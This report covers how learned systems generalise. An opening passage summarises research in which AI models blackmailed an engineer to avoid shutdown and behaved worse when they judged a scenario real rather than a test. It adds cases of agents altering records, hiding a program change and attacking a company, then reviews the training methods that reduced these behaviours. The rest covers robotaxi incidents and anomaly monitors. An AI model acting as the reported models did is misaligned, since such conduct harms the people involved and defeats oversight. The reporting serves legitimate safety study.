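The content of the training conversations may matter more than whether they include tools. In a 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that the situation was a test. The opposite happened in the simulated hacking exercise. This may be because suspecting a test of ethics encourages good behaviour, while a hacking exercise seems to permit an attack.

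Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour used chat without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to fix the problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 further. They measured how often the model chose the harmful option, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

| Added training data | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
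| similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| more of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In those conversations the model only gives advice, with no tools and no dilemma of its own, yet it learned to behave better as an agent from a small fraction of the data.

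Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, training on the advice format left the rate of harmful choices at 19%, barely better than with no added training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than demonstrations. The rewriting may also have improved the advice itself, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of better advice.

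They also tried teaching the principles directly, by training a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a similar experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations helped less, but it still helped, even though the tools weren't useful in those conversations.

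The training approaches differed in how well they worked in new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. In very different situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways. Opus 4.5 never chose the harmful option in the agentic misalignment tests, but a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes new failures in other simulated jobs, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program.

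By May 2026, Anthropic had applied these methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company. Training that rewards an agent for stopping might have helped. Anthropic had early versions of tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. The released model averaged about 4.1 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, while a copy trained on a wider range of tasks about appropriate boundaries averaged about 2.8.

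## Driving: held-out traffic combinations and robotaxi incidents

Before turning across a busy road, a driver has to predict where everyone else will be in a few seconds. LongComp, the study by Stoler and colleagues from the first section, tested how well a learned model predicts this in new combinations of traffic conditions. It used about 500,000 paths of cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a public Waymo dataset. Waymo runs thousands of driverless taxis (robotaxis) in US cities. The model has to predict 8 seconds of a road user's movement from the previous 1.1 seconds.

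### How LongComp holds out pairings

Stoler and colleagues built their tests from pairings of an ego context (the road user whose path the model predicts) and a social context (the others nearby):

1. They described each ego context with 346 numbers, such as speed, the curve of the path and the distance to the nearest stop sign. Each social context took 1,443 numbers, covering such things as who is ahead, who is crossing and how fast they are getting closer.
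2. A neural network compressed each description to 16 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into 11 ego groups and 11 social groups. That makes 121 possible pairings for each type of road user.
3. They rated each group's difficulty by how far a simple forecast missed, using a standard method that roughly assumes people keep moving as they are.
4. To test new parts, they removed the hardest ego and social groups from training altogether.
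5. To test new combinations, they did the same but then put back half of each removed group's pairings.

Suppose cars making sharp turns are one of the hardest ego groups. In the test of new parts, the model trains on no sharp turns. In the test of new combinations, it might train on sharp turns in light traffic and behind another car, but not on sharp turns with a cyclist crossing ahead.

The model predicts six possible paths, each with a probability, and its error is that of the path closest to the actual one. The table compares its errors on familiar and held-out pairings.

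| Error | New combinations | New parts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole path | 2.11 m → 2.11 m (+0.2%) | 1.97 m → 2.12 m (+7.8%) |
| At the end of the path | 4.63 m → 4.99 m (+7.8%) | 4.33 m → 5.15 m (+19.0%) |
| At the end, with a penalty for low confidence | 5.12 → 5.47 (+6.9%) | 4.82 → 5.65 (+17.4%) |
| Average rise | 5.0% | 14.7% |

New parts therefore raised the error about three times as much as new combinations. Measured by the simple forecast, both test sets were about 20% harder than the matching familiar data, so a difference in overall difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The result supports the hope that familiar parts help. After 8 seconds, the best prediction for a new combination was only 36 centimetres further off than for a familiar one.

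Stoler and colleagues then added two components to the model. One mixes the outputs of several small networks according to the ego and social contexts, and the other trains the model to estimate how hard each case is. They report that these reduced the gaps to 2.8% for new combinations and 11.5% for new parts, but both figures compare the improved model's errors on held-out pairings with the original model's errors on familiar ones. The improved model's own errors were about 7% higher on new combinations and 13% higher on new parts than on familiar pairings. The additions improved predictions in both tests, but in the test of new combinations they helped more with familiar pairings, so that gap grew.

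These figures measure prediction error, not crash rates, and they come from a model with only about 2.5 million parameters that doesn't drive. An average rise of 5% in error could mean that every prediction got slightly worse, or that most stayed the same and a few became dangerously wrong. Scoring only the best of six predicted paths is also generous, because on the road there is no way to tell in advance which one will be most accurate. Stoler and colleagues point out that recorded datasets lack truly safety-critical situations, so even the hardest groups consist of fairly ordinary driving.

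### A person pushing a bicycle, and a person under a car

Incident reports cover situations that such datasets lack. The reports aren't a representative sample of driving, but they show how familiar parts can combine into something dangerous.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left enough time to stop. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its design did not account for people crossing the road outside pedestrian crossings. When the software finally identified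 an imminent collision, a rule meant to prevent needless braking delayed its response by a second.

People, bicycles and dark roads are all familiar. But a bicycle in a traffic lane normally travels along it, while a bicycle with someone walking beside it may be crossing. The right prediction depends on both the person and the bicycle, and a system that must choose one label loses the information that they are together. The car's human safety driver was also looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and criticised Uber's safety management.

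In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which can be a sensible response to a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall notice the following month, Cruise blamed collision-detection software that could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was.

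Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another. But if a person is trapped under the car, it should stay where it is. Separate tests of the car's braking for pedestrians and its behaviour after minor collisions would not have revealed the problem. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permit, saying its vehicles were "not safe for public operation" (Hawkins, 2023, *California DMV suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit ‘effective immediately’*).

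### Buses that a car should not make way for

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Making way for a bus and waiting for one are both familiar tasks, but they can require opposite actions.

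*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives Waymo's account of how stopping for a school bus came into conflict with making way for it. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on. The features for making way were older and had not caused this behaviour before. The failure therefore involved an interaction inside the software, between the new prediction method and an existing feature, as well as one on the road.

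The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still extended. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the problem but no collisions, and it finished installing a fix on 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized making way over waiting for the children.

In October 2025, after media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district also told NHTSA that five more had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*,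 2025). NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported violations came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

That shows that the fix didn't end the problem. The conflict that Waymo described may have been only one of several reasons why its cars passed school buses. It doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year.

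Several ordinary reasons for caution can also combine near a school. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. A parked SUV, a school and drop-off time each justify driving a little more slowly, and together they make it likely that a child is hidden behind the SUV. Nobody has established that any part of the software failed, and a careful human driver might also have hit the child.

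### Closed lanes and other hazards

Waymo's cars had plenty of experience with construction zones and also drove on freeways, but they had trouble when the two were combined. When the company paused its freeway service in May 2026, it said that its cars drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

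NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past signs closing the ramps and into planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a Bay Area couple said their robotaxi sped through a construction zone with police following.

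Waymo said that in the May incidents the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second fault is easy to miss in testing. Suppose a driving system assigns a penalty to each option and chooses the option with the lowest penalty. Staying in its lane has a penalty of h if there is a hazard ahead, and moving over has a penalty of z if the next lane is closed. Both penalties are otherwise zero, and the car stays in its lane if they are equal.

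| Hazard ahead? | Next lane closed? | Cost of staying | Cost of moving over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | h | 0 | moves over |
| no | yes | 0 | z | stays |
| yes | yes | h | z | moves over if h is greater than z |

Any positive h and z give the right answer in the first two situations. With h = 5 and z = 3, the car passes both tests but drives into the roadworks in the third situation. With h = 3 and z = 5, it passes both and stays out of the roadworks. More tests of hazards alone or closed lanes alone can't distinguish these two systems, because only the third situation depends on which of h and z is larger. A real car could also brake, and Waymo hasn't published how its software ranks hazards, but any system that trades one danger against another has to rank them correctly.

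In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down if the car might be in one. It resumed freeway service on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes marked closed by cones.

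A new combination might explain the spring incidents, but it is a poor explanation for the autumn ones, because by then Waymo had known about freeway roadworks for months and had changed its software to deal with them. Perhaps the layout of the cones or the traffic around them was new in a way that "freeway" and "construction zone" don't capture. As with the lamp in the robot arm section, whether the situation counts as new depends on how finely someone divides it into parts. Waymo hasn't published enough detail to settle the question.

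### Police instructions and dark traffic lights

The day after those three cars entered the closed lanes, another Waymo tried to get past a rolling roadblock. In this manoeuvre, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a police car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This creates a gap in the traffic, which gives workers time to remove debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo drove onto the shoulder to overtake, but the police blocked it.

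A slow car ahead and a police car with flashing lights are both common. Drivers normally overtake the slow car if there is room, and pull aside if the police car comes up from behind. In a rolling roadblock, the slow car is a police car holding back traffic on purpose, so the right response is to stay behind it. Hogan recalls being confused by one after moving to California, but slowing down anyway because an officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want other drivers to race.

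Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A rolling roadblock can happen on an open stretch of freeway. By Waymo's description, the improvement would not have applied there unless the car had also detected a possible construction zone. A fix limited to one combination of conditions may leave the same weakness in others.

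The DMV soon banned Waymo from California's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV cited the roadblock and three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame, and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US. On 19 November, it filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes.

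The other recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car apparently started moving again once the officer was hidden.

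This interaction is spread over time. A car at a green light with no officer in sight should normally go, but it should wait if an officer told it to stop five seconds ago and a lorry has since driven between them. The car has to remember the instruction and treat it as still in force, because the current camera images could be identical in both cases. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

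A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo vehicles stopped and blocked the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation of its decision from a remote worker, and so many cars sent requests at once that they delayed one another's answers.

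Stopping to ask for help is cautious when one car does it at a broken light, but it doesn't work when hundreds of cars do it together. Each junction would seem familiar if we listed only the conditions around a single vehicle. The number of other cars asking for help at the same moment changed the right response, and that number might not appear on any list of road conditions.

### When the car detects the danger and drives on

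On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio (Quartz, 2026), an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The report described the defect as slowing but not stopping for possible floodwater on higher-speed roads.

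The car recognized the water in this case but responded wrongly. The problem was limited to higher-speed roads, which suggests that the car's reaction depended on the kind of road. A plausible reason for such a design is that stopping suddenly on a fast road risks a crash from behind, and most water on roads is shallow enough to cross. But the car has to stop for deep water on any road. It is hard to say whether the situation was a new combination of familiar parts. Puddles and fast roads were surely familiar, but water too deep to cross may have been a new part. The filing doesn't include how often such water appeared in the training data.

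Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This can be a good remedy, because a car that avoids a flooded road can't respond to it wrongly, and the driving system needs no new ability to combine familiar parts.

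But the company then has to predict where the dangerous combination will occur. The following month, during intense rain in Atlanta, another empty Waymo came to a flooded road. Waymo said the car stopped, which is better than driving on, but the restrictions had evidently not kept it away from the water. Excluding freeways from the design domain is easier because their locations are mapped, but it removes a large part of the service.

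### Learned component or written rule?

An engineer needs to know whether a network failed to recognise something, such as cones, or the software followed a bad rule, because fixing one won't correct the other. The public record seldom makes clear which happened.

| Incident | What went wrong, as far as the record shows | Learned or written? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | changing labels, lost tracking history, delayed braking | probably both |
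| Cruise, San Francisco | the car pulled over with a person underneath | the pull-over was a programmed response, but a wrong reading of the collision triggered it |
| School buses | changed predictions triggered the features for making way | not stated, but the predictions were probably learned |
| Power cut | requests for confirmation overwhelmed the staff | a written procedure |
| Flooded road | the car detected the water but did not stop | not stated |
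| Freeway roadworks | construction zones missed or given too little priority | not stated |
| Rolling roadblock | the car tried to overtake | not stated |
| Officer out of view | the car did not keep following the instruction | not stated |

Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in all three of its recall reports, from 2025, May 2026 and July 2026, although the reports describe the behaviour elsewhere. Wilkins quotes an official description that refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That wording could describe a weakness in a vision network, a bad rule for choosing lanes, or both.

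These incidents are therefore weaker evidence about learned policies than the experiments in earlier sections, but they bear directly on the safety claim. In the school bus case, the features for making way had worked until Waymo changed the predictions they relied on. In the power cut, each car could follow a cautious procedure while the fleet blocked the streets. A company has to check what happens when two parts of its system are active at once, whether those parts are written rules or networks.

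### What the crash rates show

Waymo has a strong counterargument. It says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure from September 2026 that Rivers repeats. In December 2025, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo also reported no collisions from the school bus violations or the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, although the cars broke important rules in both cases.

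Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers can be biased in either direction. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision that causes any damage, including scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. Counting all of those against police records for human drivers would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Waymo could look better than it is if its cars avoided difficult roads or bad weather that the human drivers in the comparison faced. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable human benchmarks. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million driverless miles. The claims data provide useful support from outside Waymo's own crash reports, but the study is not fully independent and predates the freeway incidents.

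Hogan, commenting independently, thinks that Waymo's cars avoid collisions well enough that the roadblock incident probably wouldn't have ended very badly, but that even a small chance of a runaway robotaxi is unacceptable. The DMV was stricter and considered repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment an imminent hazard, even though nobody had been hurt.

The crash rates and the incidents don't contradict each other, because an average gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose that human drivers have one serious crash per million miles, and a robotaxi has 0.05 on ordinary roads. Suppose also that one mile in every 10,000 involves something unusual, such as a closed freeway lane, and that the robotaxi crashes there at 100 times the average human rate:

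0.05 + 100 × (1/10,000) = 0.06 serious crashes per million miles

The robotaxi would still have 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which would make passengers as a group much safer. But the remaining risk would fall heavily on people who work on closed lanes, and the average would not show this.

The number of incidents is also hard to turn into a rate. If Waymo's cars still drove through 10,000 construction zones a day in the autumn, the eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November would amount to about one per 46,000 drives through a zone. But some of those zones, perhaps most, were on city streets, while the incidents happened on freeways. The rate per freeway closure could be many times higher, and Waymo hasn't published it.

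Fleets also fail differently from human drivers. One tired driver who misses a closure sign doesn't make other drivers miss it, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so seven Waymos could enter closed lanes on the same day. A fleet's mistakes can therefore cluster at the same roadworks or during the same storm or power cut. The advantage is that one software update, if it works, can correct every car.

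### Two ways to deal with the long tail

Engineers call the many rare situations on the road the long tail. Each is unlikely, but a large fleet meets some of them every day. Stoler and colleagues argue that there are too many for developers to rely on collecting real examples of each, so they look for models that can handle combinations missing from the data. They also doubt that general pretraining on huge datasets will be enough for driving.

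Waymo publicly emphasises learning from experience. It described the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" to refining the technology as it expands into more complex environments. Hogan expects developers will have to solve the odd cases one at a time, "recall by recall", much as people learn them. A company can train a model to generalize and also correct the failures it finds.

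The second approach works better the more widely each correction generalizes. The long tail will shrink quickly if an update for cones on one freeway also teaches the car to respect cones on every other freeway. If the update covers only the reported layout, the company will need a new one for each variation. Waymo's record on school buses and closed lanes is discouraging, because similar failures recurred after the fixes. However, successful fixes attract less attention, and nobody outside the company can count them.

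A public list of what each update was tested on would let investigators check, after an incident, whether the combination involved had been tested. For closed lanes, the list could show whether engineers had tried cones together with a slow vehicle, a police car or debris in the next lane, as well as cones alone. It would not prove that untested combinations were safe.

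## Detecting familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements

Waymo's updates dealt with failures that had already happened. A monitor running beside the driving system could instead raise an alarm when a scene might mislead the system, even if nobody has reported such a scene before. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on two problems that people had encountered in Tesla cars. Autopilot had disengaged behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and cars had braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards.

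The researchers call such a scene a semantic anomaly, meaning an unusual combination of familiar things that misleads the system as a whole, even though no single component is clearly at fault. The car correctly detected traffic lights, and cars should normally obey them. But whether a car should obey a light depends on what the light is attached to, so the parts of the scene interact.

The monitor works as follows:

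1. Twice a second, an object detector turns the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings, such as "traffic light on a truck".
2. A program puts the list into a prompt with a worked example, in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.
3. A language model answers four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it could influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
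4. The model labels the whole scene normal or anomalous.

Elhafsi and colleagues built 69 scenarios in a driving simulator. Misleading objects made the simulated car stop in dangerous places, such as in the middle of a junction or on a freeway. They compared their monitor with two older kinds of detector. SCOD estimates how uncertain the object detector is, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of ordinary scenes.

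| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards | Traffic lights on trucks | Strange objects (such as an elephant) | All anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with perfect descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 21% |

The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, but counted false alarms check by check. If an anomaly stayed in view for ten checks, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of checks would catch it with probability 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false-alarm rate and caught only 48% of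 anomalies.

The row with perfect descriptions shows that the object detector caused most of the errors, sometimes by describing a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. But even an 8% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every six seconds. At ordinary traffic lights, the full system raised a false alarm in 46% of checks, or nearly once a second.

### Why a score for unusualness can miss the scene

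Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 scenes. In 500 of them a traffic light hangs from a pole, and in the other 500 a truck carries a crate. A detector could score each object by its surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of training scenes that contain it. Each of the four objects appears in half the scenes, so each has a surprise of 1 bit.

| Object | Attached to | Training scenes | Surprise of object + attachment |
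|---|---|---|---|
| traffic light | pole | 500 | 1 + 1 = 2 bits |
| crate | truck | 500 | 1 + 1 = 2 bits |
| traffic light | truck | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 bits |

The unseen pair gets the same score as the ordinary scenes, so no threshold can separate them. A detector that scored whole pairs would catch it but would also flag every harmless pair missing from the data.

A related problem is that scores based on whole images can rise less for a dangerous rearrangement than for a harmless change of scenery. Suppose ordinary changes in weather and scenery put a typical image at a distance of 20 from the closest training image, and the alarm sounds at 30. If moving the traffic light from a pole to a truck adds 2, the dangerous scene scores 22 and goes undetected. A harmless but unfamiliar street might score 35 and set off the alarm.

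SCOD did best with the trucks, partly because the object detector often failed to recognise the simulated truck, which gave SCOD a real perception error to find. SCOD is also useful for the errors it was designed to detect. When the object detector made a plain mistake in an ordinary scene, SCOD raised an alarm 80% of the time and the language model 9%, with false-alarm rates of 46% and 42% respectively. The language model can miss these mistakes because a wrong list of objects can still describe a plausible street.

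Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define an anomaly directly in terms of pairs:

A(image) = 1 if some pair of objects has a relation R(oᵢ, oⱼ) outside the expected context C, and 0 otherwise

For the truck, the relation is "carried on". Like pairwise coverage, this definition misses dangers that arise only when three things are present together. Nobody could list everything in C, so the researchers rely on the general knowledge of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input.

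The method makes the model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the environment before it judges the scene. On real driving photographs, the share of anomalies caught was about 18.5 percentage points higher than with simpler prompts. A smaller model trained on labels produced this way, some of them corrected by people, caught 90.8% of anomalies and had an accuracy of 93.8%. If half of the test images were anomalous, its false-alarm rate was about 3%. At that rate, if only one image in 10,000 were anomalous, as might happen on the road, there would be about 350 false alarms for every real detection.

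### A fast alarm and a slow decision

A monitor also has to be fast enough. In Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason about a scene. A car at 50 km/h travels 262 metres in that time. The researchers' system, AESOP, therefore separates the alarm from the decision:

1. Before deployment, a language model converts descriptions of ordinary scenes into vectors, and the system stores them.
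2. In operation, the model converts each new description into a vector e. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is s(e) = −max cos(e, eᵢ), where the eᵢ are the stored vectors, so the score is high when nothing similar is in the store. The alarm threshold lets 95% of ordinary scenes pass.
3. An alarm starts a slower language model, which decides whether the scene is harmless or chooses a prepared fallback, such as landing a drone in a field.
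4. Meanwhile, a planner keeps to a path from which the drone can still reach every fallback on offer. This usually makes it slow down.

AESOP's alarm also scores unusualness, but it can compare descriptions instead of images. It compares "traffic light on a truck" as a single phrase, so the unusual pair in effect becomes a new part. The table shows results from simulated driving.

| What the detector compares | Time to compute the vector | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
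|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, using MPNet (110 million parameters) | 0.03 s | 69% | 5% |
| Descriptions, using Mistral (7 billion) | 0.32 s | 95% | 5% |
| Images, using CLIP | – | 86% | 5% |
| Images, using CLIP, with only other routes in the store | – | 99% | 57% |

The first two rows use perfect lists of objects, so they leave out the errors that caused most of the earlier monitor's trouble. MPNet took about 0.05 seconds per image, including object detection, which was fast enough to run on a real drone, but it missed three in ten anomalies in the driving test. In the last row, CLIP raised alarms at harmless streets because they looked new.

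In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP always got the drone to the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a fallback only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. This is strong evidence for planning around the delay, but the simulated model always answered within 1.5 seconds, while GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds in the hardware timings. The success rates also don't measure whether the model chose the right fallback. In a separate test on descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

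Monitors have since become faster. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a robot monitor that warns in under 100 milliseconds, but notes that misunderstandings of meaning still require more advanced reasoning. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut a vision-language model's time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second. On driving videos, the model caught 77% of hazards, but only 38% of its alarms were for real hazards.

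A more heavily compressed version caught 11% of hazards, but its overall accuracy was higher, at 69% compared with 60%, because it rarely raised an alarm and most of the video segments contained no hazard. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the version that missed 89% of hazards. On video, neither version met the researchers' targets of catching 90% of hazards and having 80% of alarms correct. The researchers say the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

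### Failures in scenes that look normal

Even a perfect detector of unusual scenes would miss many failures, because systems also fail in ordinary ones. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) compares two systems that label points from a laser scanner as moving or still. One learned from human labels and the other from how points moved between scans. They disagreed on about 5% of points across more than 20,000 frames of regular driving. Bogdoll inspected the frames by hand and found walking pedestrians labelled as still and a parked car labelled as moving. In rare cases both systems made the same mistake, so comparing them could not reveal it.

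Disagreement rose to 27% in scenes with labelled anomalies from a related dataset, so unusual scenes seem harder. But ordinary scenes are far more common. If one scene in 1,000 were unusual, more than 99% of disagreements would occur in ordinary scenes at these rates. The study covers only one task, and a wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong action, but it is good evidence against monitoring only for unusual scenes.

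Elhafsi and colleagues found a similar problem with a robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. When they added an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, their monitor flagged 86% of the scenes. But it flagged 90% of the attempts that succeeded and 83% of those that failed, so its alarms didn't predict failure. With an unrelated object on the table, the arm failed in 114 of 250 attempts, and the monitor flagged only 17 of those failures. The arm also failed about 30% of the time with nothing added, often by reaching for empty parts of the table.

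### The monitor has to recombine parts too

A language-model monitor is itself a learned system, and an unfamiliar arrangement can mislead it. In one of the driving scenes, the monitor's description correctly placed the stop sign on a billboard, but the language model classified it as normal because a car should be able to obey stop signs. Listing the same objects in a different order reversed the answer. That model is several years old. Current ones reason much better, but recent work still finds the same kind of weakness.

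*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the car acted correctly instead of how strange the scene is. A vision-language model watches a video that ends before the crucial moment and predicts what the car should do. The monitor compares this prediction with what the car did. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign but should not drive over a charged fire hose. On 235 generated videos, the method caught 77% of wrong actions, compared with 54% when the model judged the video in one step, but false alarms rose from 7% to 12%.

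In one variant, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard in an unusual form. It took 46.9 seconds on a typical video, so for now it is suited only to reviewing drives afterwards.

The researchers also trained the model on some of the videos. Its accuracy was 93.6% when the training set included other versions of the test scenes, but only about 73% when they held out whole groups of scenes. A developer who split the videos at random would have greatly overestimated how well the monitor handled new arrangements.

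*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that guardrails for general-purpose robots may have to be "safety generalists" themselves. Written rules only partly remove this need, because someone has to anticipate the hazard. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule against weapons, which works only if the system recognises that a hammer can be a weapon.

An imperfect monitor can still help if it fails in different scenes from the system it monitors. Suppose a driving system fails in one scene in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of those failures. One scene in 10,000 then goes wrong without an alarm. If the monitor instead misses half of the failures, because the same arrangements cause errors in both systems, the figure rises to one in 2,000. Such shared errors are more likely when both systems use the same camera or a similar pretrained model, and *Physical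 AI* (2026) warns that a shared fault can disable several safeguards at once.

### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Stopping the car is not always a safe response to an alarm. In the billboard simulations, the car's mistake was to stop for a picture of a stop sign. A monitor that correctly spotted the picture and then stopped the car on the freeway would create the danger it was meant to prevent. The car should ignore the picture and keep going. Even when stopping is right, the car also has to stay stopped, which the Cruise robotaxi did not do.

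In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) point out that some earlier work assumes a robot can freeze until a person takes over. On a vessel, a takeover may need more than 20 seconds, and staying put beside a fire could be dangerous. Their system draws several short routes across open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model chooses one or holds position. A human operator can override it at any time. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, its choices matched people's judgements more closely than rules based only on geometry, and it moved the vessel further from fires. Models that answered in under 10 seconds did almost as well at scene understanding as slower ones.

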